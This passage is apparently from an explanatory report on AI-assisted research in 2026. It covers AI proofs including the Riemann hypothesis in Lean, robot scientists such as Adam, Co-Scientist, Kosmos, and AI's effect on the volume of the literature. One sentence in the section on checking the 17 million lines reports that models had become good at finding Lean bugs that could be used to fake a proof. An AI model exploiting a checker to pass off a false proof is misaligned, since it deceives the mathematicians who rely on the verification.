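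Some of the results also contradicted what experts had believed. The work needed to multiply two $n$ by $n$ grids of numbers grows like $n^\omega$. The school method has $\omega = 3$, so doubling $n$ multiplies the work by eight. Many computer scientists were confident that the best possible value was 2. The October release lowered the best known $\omega$ from about 2.37 to 9/4, and on 24 November OpenAI proved that it can go no lower, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. Doubling $n$ therefore multiplies the work by at least about 4.8, rather than the 4 that $\omega = 2$ would give. A model that only repeated the majority view in its training data would not have reached this answer.

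### From a long proof to three pages

Another October result shows how quickly mathematicians can simplify an AI proof. It concerns Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical values at which certain functions from number theory would equal zero. If they existed, the prime numbers would behave very strangely. Andrew Granville and others had spent decades trying to rule them out, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, and OpenAI's proof did so.

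Digestion is the work of simplifying, explaining and connecting a correct result until a community can use it. Within weeks of the release, mathematicians were posting shorter and shorter versions of the Landau–Siegel proof. Ben Green of the University of Oxford found an elegant one in conversations with Astra and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Others used AI to simplify Green's version, and Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, got it down to three pages. He says he wanted to use more elementary tools and that the shorter length was a side effect.

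Bryce Kerr, who wrote another of the new versions, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks a model for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks more questions when he gets stuck. He compares this to asking a human author to explain a paper.

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and they formalized the proof in Lean the next day. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

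In November, an AI proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture implies that, for a broad class of yes-or-no questions, quantum computers can't have an enormous advantage on most inputs. Most experts had expected this, according to *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026).

Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI proved the same theorem within a day of each other. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas are identical except that some of the plus signs in the permanent are minus signs in the determinant. The determinant has short calculations, and since the 1970s computer scientists had suspected that the permanent has none. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both companies proved this for almost every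 number system, and that Anthropic's proof gives a somewhat stronger bound. The question of whether the permanent has short calculations is an algebraic version of the P versus NP problem, which remains open.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann related the distribution of the prime numbers to the zeros of a function now called the zeta function. He thought it very probable that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on the line where the real part of the input is 1/2. If they do, the usual estimate of how many primes there are below $x$ is never off by much more than $\sqrt{x}$. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, for example, and the estimate is too high by about 38,000.

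Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". A proof would make all of them unconditional. The generalised hypothesis is the same claim about a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. According to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, OpenAI's October release had already proved a weaker version, in which the zeros may lie up to 3/8 away from the line.

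On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of both hypotheses that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. In his announcement, he says that solving the problem had been his secret ambition since his student days. He had tried to learn every tool he could imagine needing, and had been working with Claude on a wide range of mathematics for months.

The idea goes back to an argument that Sergei Stepanov used to prove an easier relative of the Riemann hypothesis. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that equals zero many times over at every solution. The number of times it equals zero at a point is called the multiplicity. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting multiplicity, so if the multiplicity is ten at each solution, there can be at most ten solutions. Checking multiplicity involves taking derivatives, and Alpöge explains that over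 the whole numbers this would mean something like differentiating a number, which makes no obvious sense.

OpenAI's proof about Landau–Siegel zeros gave Levent Alpöge a starting point for proving the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. He recognised it as Stepanov's argument without the multiplicity. His timeline begins on 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates its last entry to 16 November. One AI result therefore helped to produce a far more important one within six weeks, which is strong evidence that the first was an advance and not only a correct theorem.

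Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting. To imitate multiplicity, he and Claude looked at theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed a long chain of them, each standing in for a further order of multiplicity. For a sum over the numbers up to $X$, the chain would have about $\sqrt{X}$ links, or a thousand when $X$ is a million. From there, Alpöge says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

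Alpöge's account is clearer about who did what than most accounts of AI results, but it is one person's recollection, and he works for the company that makes Claude. Claude also compiled the timeline. Alpöge warns that where Claude was the expert, he is paraphrasing a summary that "might make zero sense".

The finished argument has three stages, according to the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026):

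1. The chains of theta lifts, with other tools from modern number theory, show that certain sums over the primes can't grow much faster than $\sqrt{x}$ over very long stretches of numbers.
2. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would make such a sum grow faster than that, so there are none.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line. Any zero to its left would have a mirror image to its right, so all of them lie on the line.

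Mathematicians already understood the second and third stages well. The difficulty is in the first.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no paper. For his own amusement, he had produced a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Its first theorem began with the observation that a number different from 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2. He thought it inappropriate to post this "unreadable travesty", and he intends to write a proper account once he understands the argument himself.

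The Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the next day, using the four checks described earlier. One concern was that the code might exploit a bug in Lean itself. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs that year, though he had never seen a model use one to fake a proof without being asked to. He had just written a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. The Lean community blog reports that con-leche, a second checker of this kind and several ordinary ones all accepted the proof.

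The community's certificate covers only Riemann's original hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026) also checked the generalised version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. One independent checker went through all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the theorems depend on and found no errors. Sutherland also confirmed that the code states both hypotheses.

No human had read the proof through. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

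### Digesting the Riemann proof

On the day of the release, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. A readable proof of blowup for the Euler equations came first, followed by the November proof for Navier–Stokes and then the Riemann proof.

Volunteers first tried to shorten the code by deleting whatever the final theorems didn't use. This could remove only about 8 per cent, and the reduced version never compiled, according to the Chinese press report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026). The volunteers also found that the final argument needed only 6.6 per cent of the code. Most of the rest built existing mathematics that Lean's library did not yet contain.

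On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a complete rewrite in two editions, one as short as possible and the other with explanations and a reading guide. Their reported lengths differ, mainly because some counts include comments and blank lines.

| Version | Lines of code | All lines | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 14.7 million | 17.4 million | 175,187 |
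| Readable edition | about 300,000 | 477,000 | 801 |
| Compact edition | about 76,000 | 113,000 | 792 |

The figures are Jay's, except for the original's number of files, which is Rubinstein's. The 14.7 million figure probably excludes the original's comments and blank lines. Counting all lines in each version, the readable edition is about 36 times shorter than the original and the compact edition about 150 times shorter. McBurnett calls the readable edition 58 times shorter because he compares all of the original's lines with only the code in the new version. The rewrite made the proof far easier to work with. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server, while the compact edition takes an hour or two on an ordinary computer. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that the compact edition proves the same five theorems.

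Jay uses the original's ratio of code to pages to estimate that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. The true figure could be quite different, because condensed code may need more explanation per line.

The written explanations are shorter but incomplete. Rubinstein used three AI systems to produce a 265-page guide to the proof for the zeta function. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements but proves none of them outright. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that lists the steps it leaves unproved. Rubinstein later added a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. A mathematician can now learn the structure of the argument but still has to rely on Lean for some of the hard parts.

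Others have started to use the method. Within ten days, the company Axiom extended it to the analogous hypothesis for families of number systems, although its result still depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet formalized in Lean. It would be very hard to build on a correct proof in this way if people had learned nothing from it.

### The human proof that failed

On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a different one, a 940-page manuscript on the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without using AI. In *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026), Vakil said that his colleague Brian Conrad had been studying the manuscript for months and had given extensive feedback, and that it was "so far looking good". The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish it.

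About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. According to McBurnett's blog, which gives the most detailed account, about ninety people and their AI agents then translated the manuscript into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. An author can correct misprints, but one of the problems was fatal. The whole argument relied on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so Masullo had assumed what he set out to prove.

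The manuscript looked like a serious mathematical paper and had passed months of expert reading. Alpöge's code was correct, though it looked nothing like a paper. It would be unfair to conclude much about human mathematicians from this, since Masullo's text was an unfinished draft that Vakil published early because of Alpöge's announcement. But the episode shows that a proof's appearance can reveal little about whether it is correct, even to an expert with plenty of time. It also shows that AI can be as useful for finding errors in human proofs as for producing new proofs.

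### How often AI fails

A single correct proof of an important open problem is enough to show that AI can contribute to an advance. It doesn't show how often AI succeeds, because a proof doesn't record the failed attempts or what they cost. OpenAI's October release is an exception because we know its results came from about 4,000 problems. *From Solvers to Research* warns that case studies of this kind can't provide a success rate for the field.

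A sceptic could therefore suspect that companies try many famous problems and announce only the few that happen to suit their models. This is reasonable for many of the results, but it doesn't explain the Riemann hypothesis very well. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as a sign of very capable AI. Forecasters had also expected it to take much longer, and a week before the announcement their estimate was 2035.

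Even so, the Riemann proof is one success by one system, working with an expert who had prepared for the problem since he was a student. We don't know how many other experts have worked just as hard with the same models and found nothing. If companies chose their problems in advance and reported every result and its cost, as First Proof does, outsiders could estimate a success rate.

That would still not test whether AI can choose problems. People chose the problems in all of these cases, as in First Proof, and had usually spent decades deciding that a problem was important. Aaronson limits his conclusion accordingly, saying that the people now in Moshkovitz's position are those who cared about solving "crisply-stated problems".

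## Discoveries checked by experiment

Biologists and chemists rarely have such precisely stated problems, and they have to settle them by experiment rather than by proof. Most AI systems that propose scientific hypotheses rely on people to run the experiments, but Ross King's robot Adam was already running its own in the 2000s.

### Adam's yeast genes

Yeast cells depend on chemical reactions, most of which need an enzyme, a protein that speeds the reaction up. A gene carries the instructions for making each enzyme. Biologists were confident that certain reactions took place in yeast but did not know which genes encoded the enzymes. *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) and Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, describe how Adam searched for the missing genes:

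1. Find a gap. Adam had a logical model of yeast's chemistry, with about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals. It picked out enzymes in the model that had no known gene.
2. Form a hypothesis. It looked up the genes for the same enzyme in other organisms and searched yeast's DNA for similar sequences. Each match gave a hypothesis that a particular yeast gene encodes a particular enzyme.
3. Derive a prediction. If the hypothesis is right, adding certain nutrients should affect a strain without the gene differently from normal yeast.
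4. Run the experiment. Robot arms took the strains from a freezer and grew them with and without the nutrients. Instruments measured the cloudiness of each culture, which increases as yeast multiplies, at least every half hour for up to five days.
5. Interpret the result. A statistical program judged whether the differences in growth were too large to be chance, and the team could use the findings to update the model for another cycle.

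Adam could start more than a thousand such experiments a day. In an earlier study, it also chose experiments to keep down the total cost of identifying genes that biologists already knew, according to *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. King's team then searched the literature to see what biologists already knew about them.

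| Evidence in the literature | Hypotheses | Supported by Adam's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 12 |
| Strong evidence that the hypothesis is right | 6 | 5 |
| Evidence of another explanation for the result | 1 | 1 |

The twelve in the top row are Adam's discoveries. The six in the second row were already known, and Adam tested them only because its database was incomplete. They were still a useful check on the method, which got five of the six right.

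In the last row, Adam concluded that a gene encoded an enzyme called glutaminase. But the gene was already known to help regulate the cell's chemistry, and that role could also explain the change in growth. Sparkes and colleagues traced the probable mistake to the model, which did not include this kind of regulation. The gene may still do both jobs.

Growth is indirect evidence of what a gene does, so the team also purified the proteins from three genes and tested them by hand. All three worked as Adam had predicted. One of these genes was among the six already in the literature, so the direct tests covered only two of the twelve discoveries, including the one for which Adam's statistical evidence was weakest.

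King, Rowland and colleagues call the new knowledge modest but not trivial. The three genes they tested by hand may solve a fifty-year-old puzzle. They also consider the objection that the answers were implicit in the model and databases people had supplied. That is partly true, but biologists had the same information and had not found the genes, in part because some yeast genes have overlapping functions and some enzymes catalyse more than one reaction.

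King's second robot, Eve, searched for drugs and found new candidates against *Plasmodium vivax*, a malaria parasite, as *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* reports.

### Co-Scientist and the stolen tails

Google's Co-Scientist works on a much wider range of questions than Adam but has no laboratory. Its several language-model agents propose hypotheses, criticise and rank them, and improve the best ones. In its best-known test, it had to explain how some stretches of DNA spread between species of bacteria.

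A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. It keeps its DNA in a protein shell called a capsid and injects the DNA through a tail, which usually fits only one species of bacterium or a few strains. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which can make their own capsids but need tails from phages. Biologists had found nearly identical cf-PICIs in several species but didn't know how they had got there.

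In *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization*, He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) found by experiment that bacteria release the tailless capsids, which then pick up loose tails from phages that infect other species. The tail determines which bacteria the DNA can enter. To test this, the team mixed capsids from one species with tails from phages of another.

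Before publishing, the researchers gave Co-Scientist the same question. José Penadés, who co-led the experiments, says in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that they deliberately chose one they had already explored. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, reports that the system took two days. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched the team's own finding that cf-PICIs use the tails of diverse phages to reach more hosts.

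Much of that answer had already been published, though. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (2023), by some of the same researchers, had reported that cf-PICIs make everything they need except the tails. The remaining step was to suggest that the tails could come from phages of other species. Co-Scientist was asked how cf-PICIs cross between species, which pointed towards this step. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), it also received the human team's introduction and list of references.

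The system still had to find that step and rank it above the alternatives, and a good specialist might have been pleased to think of it. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing who had worked on Adam, told Horizons that she wasn't surprised an AI could combine existing information in this way. She called Google's study "more of a showcase paper" because it gave few technical details, and said other scientists couldn't readily replicate it without working with Google. Replicating it may be getting easier, since Google DeepMind (2026) has announced a tool that lets individual researchers use the system.

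The headline of PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* compares the system's answer with a decade of human work. The human team spent much of that decade on experiments, and Co-Scientist didn't run any. It would be fairer to compare the two days Co-Scientist took with the time the team took to think of the hypothesis.

In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) also assessed the system's five highest-ranked hypotheses and reported that some opened new lines of research in their laboratories. If experiments confirm one of these hypotheses, that will be better evidence of an advance than the match was, because nobody knew the answer beforehand.

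Co-Scientist also suggested existing drugs, and combinations of drugs, for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some of them inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. These results support those suggestions but don't show that the drugs help patients. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of such systems, notes that expert scientists guided the work and decided which suggestions to test. The system also suggested molecules for drugs to target in liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver, and drugs aimed at them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells.

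### Two cases against the seven criteria

King's criteria for a machine discovery, listed in the first section, give very different results for Adam's yeast genes and Co-Scientist's answer about cf-PICIs.

| Criterion | Adam's twelve gene functions | Co-Scientist's cf-PICI hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine novelty | Yes, according to the team's literature search | No: the human team already had the answer |
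| Causal machine contribution | Yes: Adam formed and tested the hypotheses, using a model that people had built | No: the discovery came first |
| Documented autonomy | Yes: a formal record links 6.6 million measurements to the reasoning | Partial: people chose the question and the background material |
| Compelling evidence | Indirect for all twelve, direct for two | Strong, but all of it from human experiments |
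| Independent verification | Partial: Adam's own builders did the manual tests | Partial: the experiments did not depend on the AI, but one team did them |
| Faithful communication | Good: the team reported the rediscoveries and a possible error | Mixed: the researchers said that they knew the answer, but some coverage credited the AI with solving the mystery |
| Repeatability | Thirteen enzymes, but one organism and one kind of experiment | Promising results on two diseases, but no count of failures |

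Adam made a small discovery, while Co-Scientist passed a well-designed test. Researchers already knew the answer and had kept it offline, as in First Proof, the trial with unpublished mathematical problems. Co-Scientist's success is evidence that it could help with an open question. But it was tested on only one question, chosen by people who knew the answer, whereas First Proof published its results on every problem in a fixed set.

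### Robin and Kosmos

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, has built two systems that, unlike Co-Scientist, analyse data as well as propose ideas.

The AI system Robin worked on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cells in a dish, and Robin analysed the data and suggested further experiments and drugs. One of the drugs, ripasudil, which was already used to treat glaucoma, increased the cells' ability to take up debris. This is a real cycle of hypothesis, test and revision, though people carried out the experiments. It would take a clinical trial to show whether ripasudil protects patients' sight.

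Kosmos analyses a data set and reads the related literature for hours at a time. Air Street Press' *Can AI discover new science?*, a newsletter from an investment firm, says that a typical run lasts about 12 hours and covers about 1,500 papers. Independent reviewers then judged whether the evidence supported the claims in its reports. They agreed with 79.4 per cent overall:

- 85.5 per cent of the claims based on data analysis
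- 82.1 per cent of the claims based on the literature
- about 60 per cent of the claims that combined evidence from different fields

Kosmos was therefore least reliable on the claims most likely to be new. A scientist who acted only on those would be wrong about two times in five. These percentages also don't measure how often Kosmos made discoveries, because a claim can be well supported without being new or important.

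*When AI Does Science* (2025) tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation and cancer more strictly. One was that the activity of 12 genes predicts how long prostate cancer patients go without a relapse after radiotherapy. The activity of many genes rises and falls together in a tumour, so even a random set of genes may predict survival fairly well. The study therefore compared Kosmos's 12 genes with thousands of random sets of 12, and did similar checks on the other two hypotheses.

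The 12 genes predicted relapse, but not clearly better than random sets of genes. A second hypothesis, that cells with a greater capacity to repair their DNA would respond more strongly to radiation in one respect, failed. The third was that the activity of two genes would predict how breast cancer cells respond. One of them, CDO1, did far better than most random genes, but the other did not. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate a success rate, but the study shows how an outsider can tell a useful lead from a merely plausible pattern without doing laboratory work.

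### Making materials and medicines

Some newer systems control laboratory equipment. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes ChemAgents, which made and analysed substances in six multistep tasks and then did a seventh task in a different laboratory. The review points out that these results show the system can carry out prescribed tasks. They don't independently confirm that the products were what the system identified them as.

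In 2023, the developers of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, reported that it had made dozens of new inorganic materials in less than three weeks. A-Lab identified the materials by matching their X-ray patterns to those expected for predicted crystals. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the patterns and argued that A-Lab had not made any new materials. Many of the materials were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions at random. The predictions had assumed that each element had its own positions. The robot had run real experiments, but the program that interpreted them was not reliable enough to support the claim.

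In medicine, some AI proposals have reached patients. BenevolentAI used AI to identify baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19, and the US Food and Drug Administration authorised that use within a year. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) cites this case and describes Insilico Medicine's ISM001-055 as the first fully AI-designed drug to have positive results in a phase II trial, which tests whether a drug seems to work in a limited number of patients. Results in patients are a much stronger check than results in a dish. A company still has to confirm a positive phase II result in a larger trial, and many drugs fail at that stage.

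In physics, too, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an algorithm that designed experiments with light which researchers first dismissed as impossible and later validated. The algorithm searched systematically, which can cover combinations that a physicist's intuition would rule out. Physicists could check a surprising design by building it, whether or not the algorithm could explain why it should work.

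### Prediction without explanation

The most widely used scientific AI systems make predictions rather than propose hypotheses. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. King notes that a public database now contains its predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Channing and Ghosh cite Google's NeuralGCM, which matches traditional weather forecasts for 10 to 15 days ahead with far less computing. Google DeepMind's three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

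A model can predict well without having found the reason for what it predicts. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues at Harvard and MIT tested this with planets. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on simulated orbits until it could predict accurately where a planet would go next. Newton explained such orbits with a single law. The gravitational force between two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ is

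$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant. If the network had learned this law, it should have been easy to adapt it to predict the forces on the planets.

It was not. Channing and Ghosh reproduce a figure showing that, after further training on forces, the network's predictions differed clearly from the true forces. When Vafa's team searched for a formula to fit the predictions, they got a complicated one that made no physical sense, and a different one when they used another sample of solar systems. The network had apparently learned rules of thumb that worked for orbits but did not transfer to a closely related question, whereas Newton's law covers orbits, falling apples and the tides.

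The experiment does not show that every accurate model lacks an explanation. This network was trained only on orbits, and another design or other training data might have led it to the law. Older programs have also found laws in readable form. One, mentioned by Sparkes and colleagues, extracted conservation laws from recordings of moving objects and produced short equations that a physicist could check and interpret.

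Channing and Ghosh would say that a better prediction is not necessarily an advance in itself, because they define scientific discovery as producing new explanatory understanding. They give the example of a model that correctly predicts how strongly a protein binds to another molecule but not which interactions are responsible. They call this a technical achievement. Their main practical worry is about new conditions. A model that has learned to predict rainfall from past seasons may fail when the climate changes, and a chemist who knows only that a drug is toxic can't tell which part of the molecule to alter.

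On the other view, a correct prediction can itself be new and important knowledge. If AlphaFold correctly predicts the unknown shape of a protein, biologists learn something new about that protein. They can use the shape to work out how the protein functions or to design a drug, so the prediction can lead to an explanation even if it doesn't contain one. Similarly, a hurricane forecast is valuable if it helps someone decide to leave in time. A better forecast doesn't have to supply the physical laws that govern storms, because meteorologists already know them.

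The second answer fits the test of advance better, because that test doesn't require an explanation. AlphaFold passes it whenever it correctly predicts an important structure that was unknown. But explanations help people find and correct mistakes. Adam's model was a set of explicit statements, so its builders could see that its doubtful conclusion about glutaminase came from a kind of regulation the model left out. When a neural network makes a wrong prediction, people can seldom tell which assumption to change.

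### Why experiments take longer than proofs

The Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its release. No program can certify a claim about yeast or leukaemia in this way, because the claim depends on facts about the world that a computer can't derive. Gottweis and colleagues warn that validating an AI-generated hypothesis can take decades.

Part of the delay is physical, because yeast takes days to grow and researchers running a clinical trial have to wait to see whether patients recover or get worse. Testing also takes several stages, since a drug that kills cancer cells in a dish can fail in animals, and one that works in animals can fail in people. A faster language model doesn't shorten any of this, though it may help researchers choose which experiments to run.

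Measurements are also noisy. King's team accepted a result if there was less than a 5 per cent chance of getting it by luck. At that threshold, a system that tests 1,000 false hypotheses will seem to confirm about 50 of them. Noise can hide true results too, and Adam failed to confirm one hypothesis that already had strong evidence in the literature. Repeating an experiment reduces such errors but takes more time and money.

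Even a clear result may have more than one explanation, as with Adam's glutaminase gene and A-Lab's X-ray patterns. When a prediction fails, the hypothesis may be wrong or the experiment may have gone wrong. King lists telling these two cases apart among the things AI scientists still have to learn.

AI systems can propose candidates much faster than laboratories can test them. Channing and Ghosh report that Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which outside researchers had made 736, or about one in 3,000.

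## What AI does to the literature as a whole

Research papers are also arriving faster than anyone can check them. arXiv is the largest repository of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv's monthly submissions doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026.

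That could mean more knowledge or just more to read. Several groups have studied databases of millions of papers to find out which. Nobody can check that many results, so they use measures a computer can calculate, such as how many papers a scientist writes, how often others cite them and how similar their topics are.

### How much more scientists write

Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues measured how researchers' output changes after they start using a language model. Their paper, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025), covers 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

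The team couldn't observe who used a model, so it inferred use from the wording of abstracts. It had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then used the differences in wording to flag later abstracts that a model had probably helped to write. The team treated an author's first flagged paper as the start of their use. After that point, authors' output rose by 36 per cent on arXiv, 53 per cent on bioRxiv and 60 per cent on SSRN, compared with similar authors who had no flagged papers.

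The increase was largest among people who probably find English harder to write. Paper output rose by between 43 and 89 per cent, depending on the repository, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by between 24 and 46 per cent for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Some of the extra papers may therefore report sound research that would otherwise have taken much longer to write up, which would benefit readers.

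The figures may exaggerate the effect of the models, though. The detector can flag an author only when the author posts a paper, so it is more likely to flag a scientist at the start of a productive year than one at the start of a quiet year. Some of the later papers would have appeared anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they also expect their detector to miss authors who heavily edit a model's text.

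The same data produced the earlier finding that complex writing, meaning long words and long sentences, is a good sign in papers written without a model and a bad one in papers written with one. Preprints from the last few months of the data had little time to get through peer review, but reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine learning conference showed the same reversal, as did a separate measure of promotional language.

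The comparison is between simpler and more complex papers within each group. It doesn't show that papers got worse on average, or whether the model-assisted papers were scientifically weaker as a group.

The change in style extends well beyond preprints. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024. In 2024, the abstracts' vocabulary became sharply more complex while their sentence structure became simpler. The researchers worry that this will make science harder for the public to follow, even as it helps more people publish in English.

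### Whether the range of topics narrows

Scientists used other kinds of AI long before ChatGPT, for example to classify images or find patterns in measurements. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; later accepted by *Nature*) covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. A language model trained for the task classified 310,957 of them (0.75 per cent) as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts. Its classifications agreed well with those of human experts on a sample.

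Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Using AI therefore appears to help a researcher's career considerably, although part of the citation advantage comes from writing more papers.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of papers and calculated how spread out each batch was. The typical batch of AI papers was 4.63 per cent less spread out than the typical batch of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

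The best explanation they found was the availability of data. AI papers cluster in areas that already have plenty of it, while a topic's popularity and funding priority made almost no difference. This fits the conditions under which Channing and Ghosh think AI methods work well, which include large, systematically produced data sets, clear measures of success and repeatable experiments. Questions about origins, such as how life began, often lack all of these.

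AI papers can cover a narrower range of topics than other papers without science as a whole narrowing. Papers that share any method, such as X-ray crystallography, probably cover fewer topics than a random selection, because the method suits only some questions. The total range of topics can shrink only if AI draws scientists away from other questions, rather than adding to the papers they would have written anyway. That may well be happening, given how much better AI users do in their careers, but comparing AI papers with other papers can't establish it.

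*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The study scored more than a million peer-reviewed papers from 2004 to 2024 for novelty and later citations, and counted a paper as creative if it did well on both. Depending on the measure, papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the most creative tenth, a large difference given that the average paper has a 10 per cent chance.

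One of Ding and colleagues' measures of novelty gives higher scores to unusual combinations of earlier knowledge, so it may favour AI automatically. A geologist who applies a neural network to rock samples combines two literatures that seldom meet, even if the conclusion about the rocks is routine. Papers that used existing AI as a tool did best on this measure, while papers that adapted AI to a particular problem did better on another, which counts new phrases. Ding and colleagues conclude that AI as a tool mostly helps scientists search among combinations of existing ideas rather than introduce new concepts.

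These results are compatible with the narrowing. If ten teams each applied a new method to the same popular data set, each paper would be an unusual combination of method and data, but the ten together would cover a very small range of topics.

Language models may also broaden what scientists read. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues used records of 246 million visits to arXiv papers to compare people arriving from Bing with people arriving from Google. Bing users opened books 26 per cent more often than before, relative to Google users, and the documents they opened were slightly newer and had fewer citations. This is somewhat stronger evidence than a comparison of chatbot users with non-users, because Microsoft, not the researchers, decided when the chatbot arrived. Opening a document does not mean reading it, but authors who adopted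 language models also cited somewhat newer works and more books.

### Journals under strain

Boboris reports that repositories have recently been receiving many more submissions per author. When a field grows because more people join it, it gains reviewers along with papers. But if the same people each write 40 per cent more papers, they also have to review 40 per cent more, or each paper gets less scrutiny.

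From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noticed that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is only about 1 per cent more per day than in September, so the limit may have slowed the growth, but one month of data is too little to tell.

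Journals have limited submissions too. *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) reports that submissions to the American Journal of Political Science rose 19 per cent in a year and that one scholar sent six manuscripts in four months. The journal now allows each person three submissions in any twelve months, with one exception a year on request. The editors know of nobody who has recently published more than three articles there in a year, so they expect to lose very little good work.

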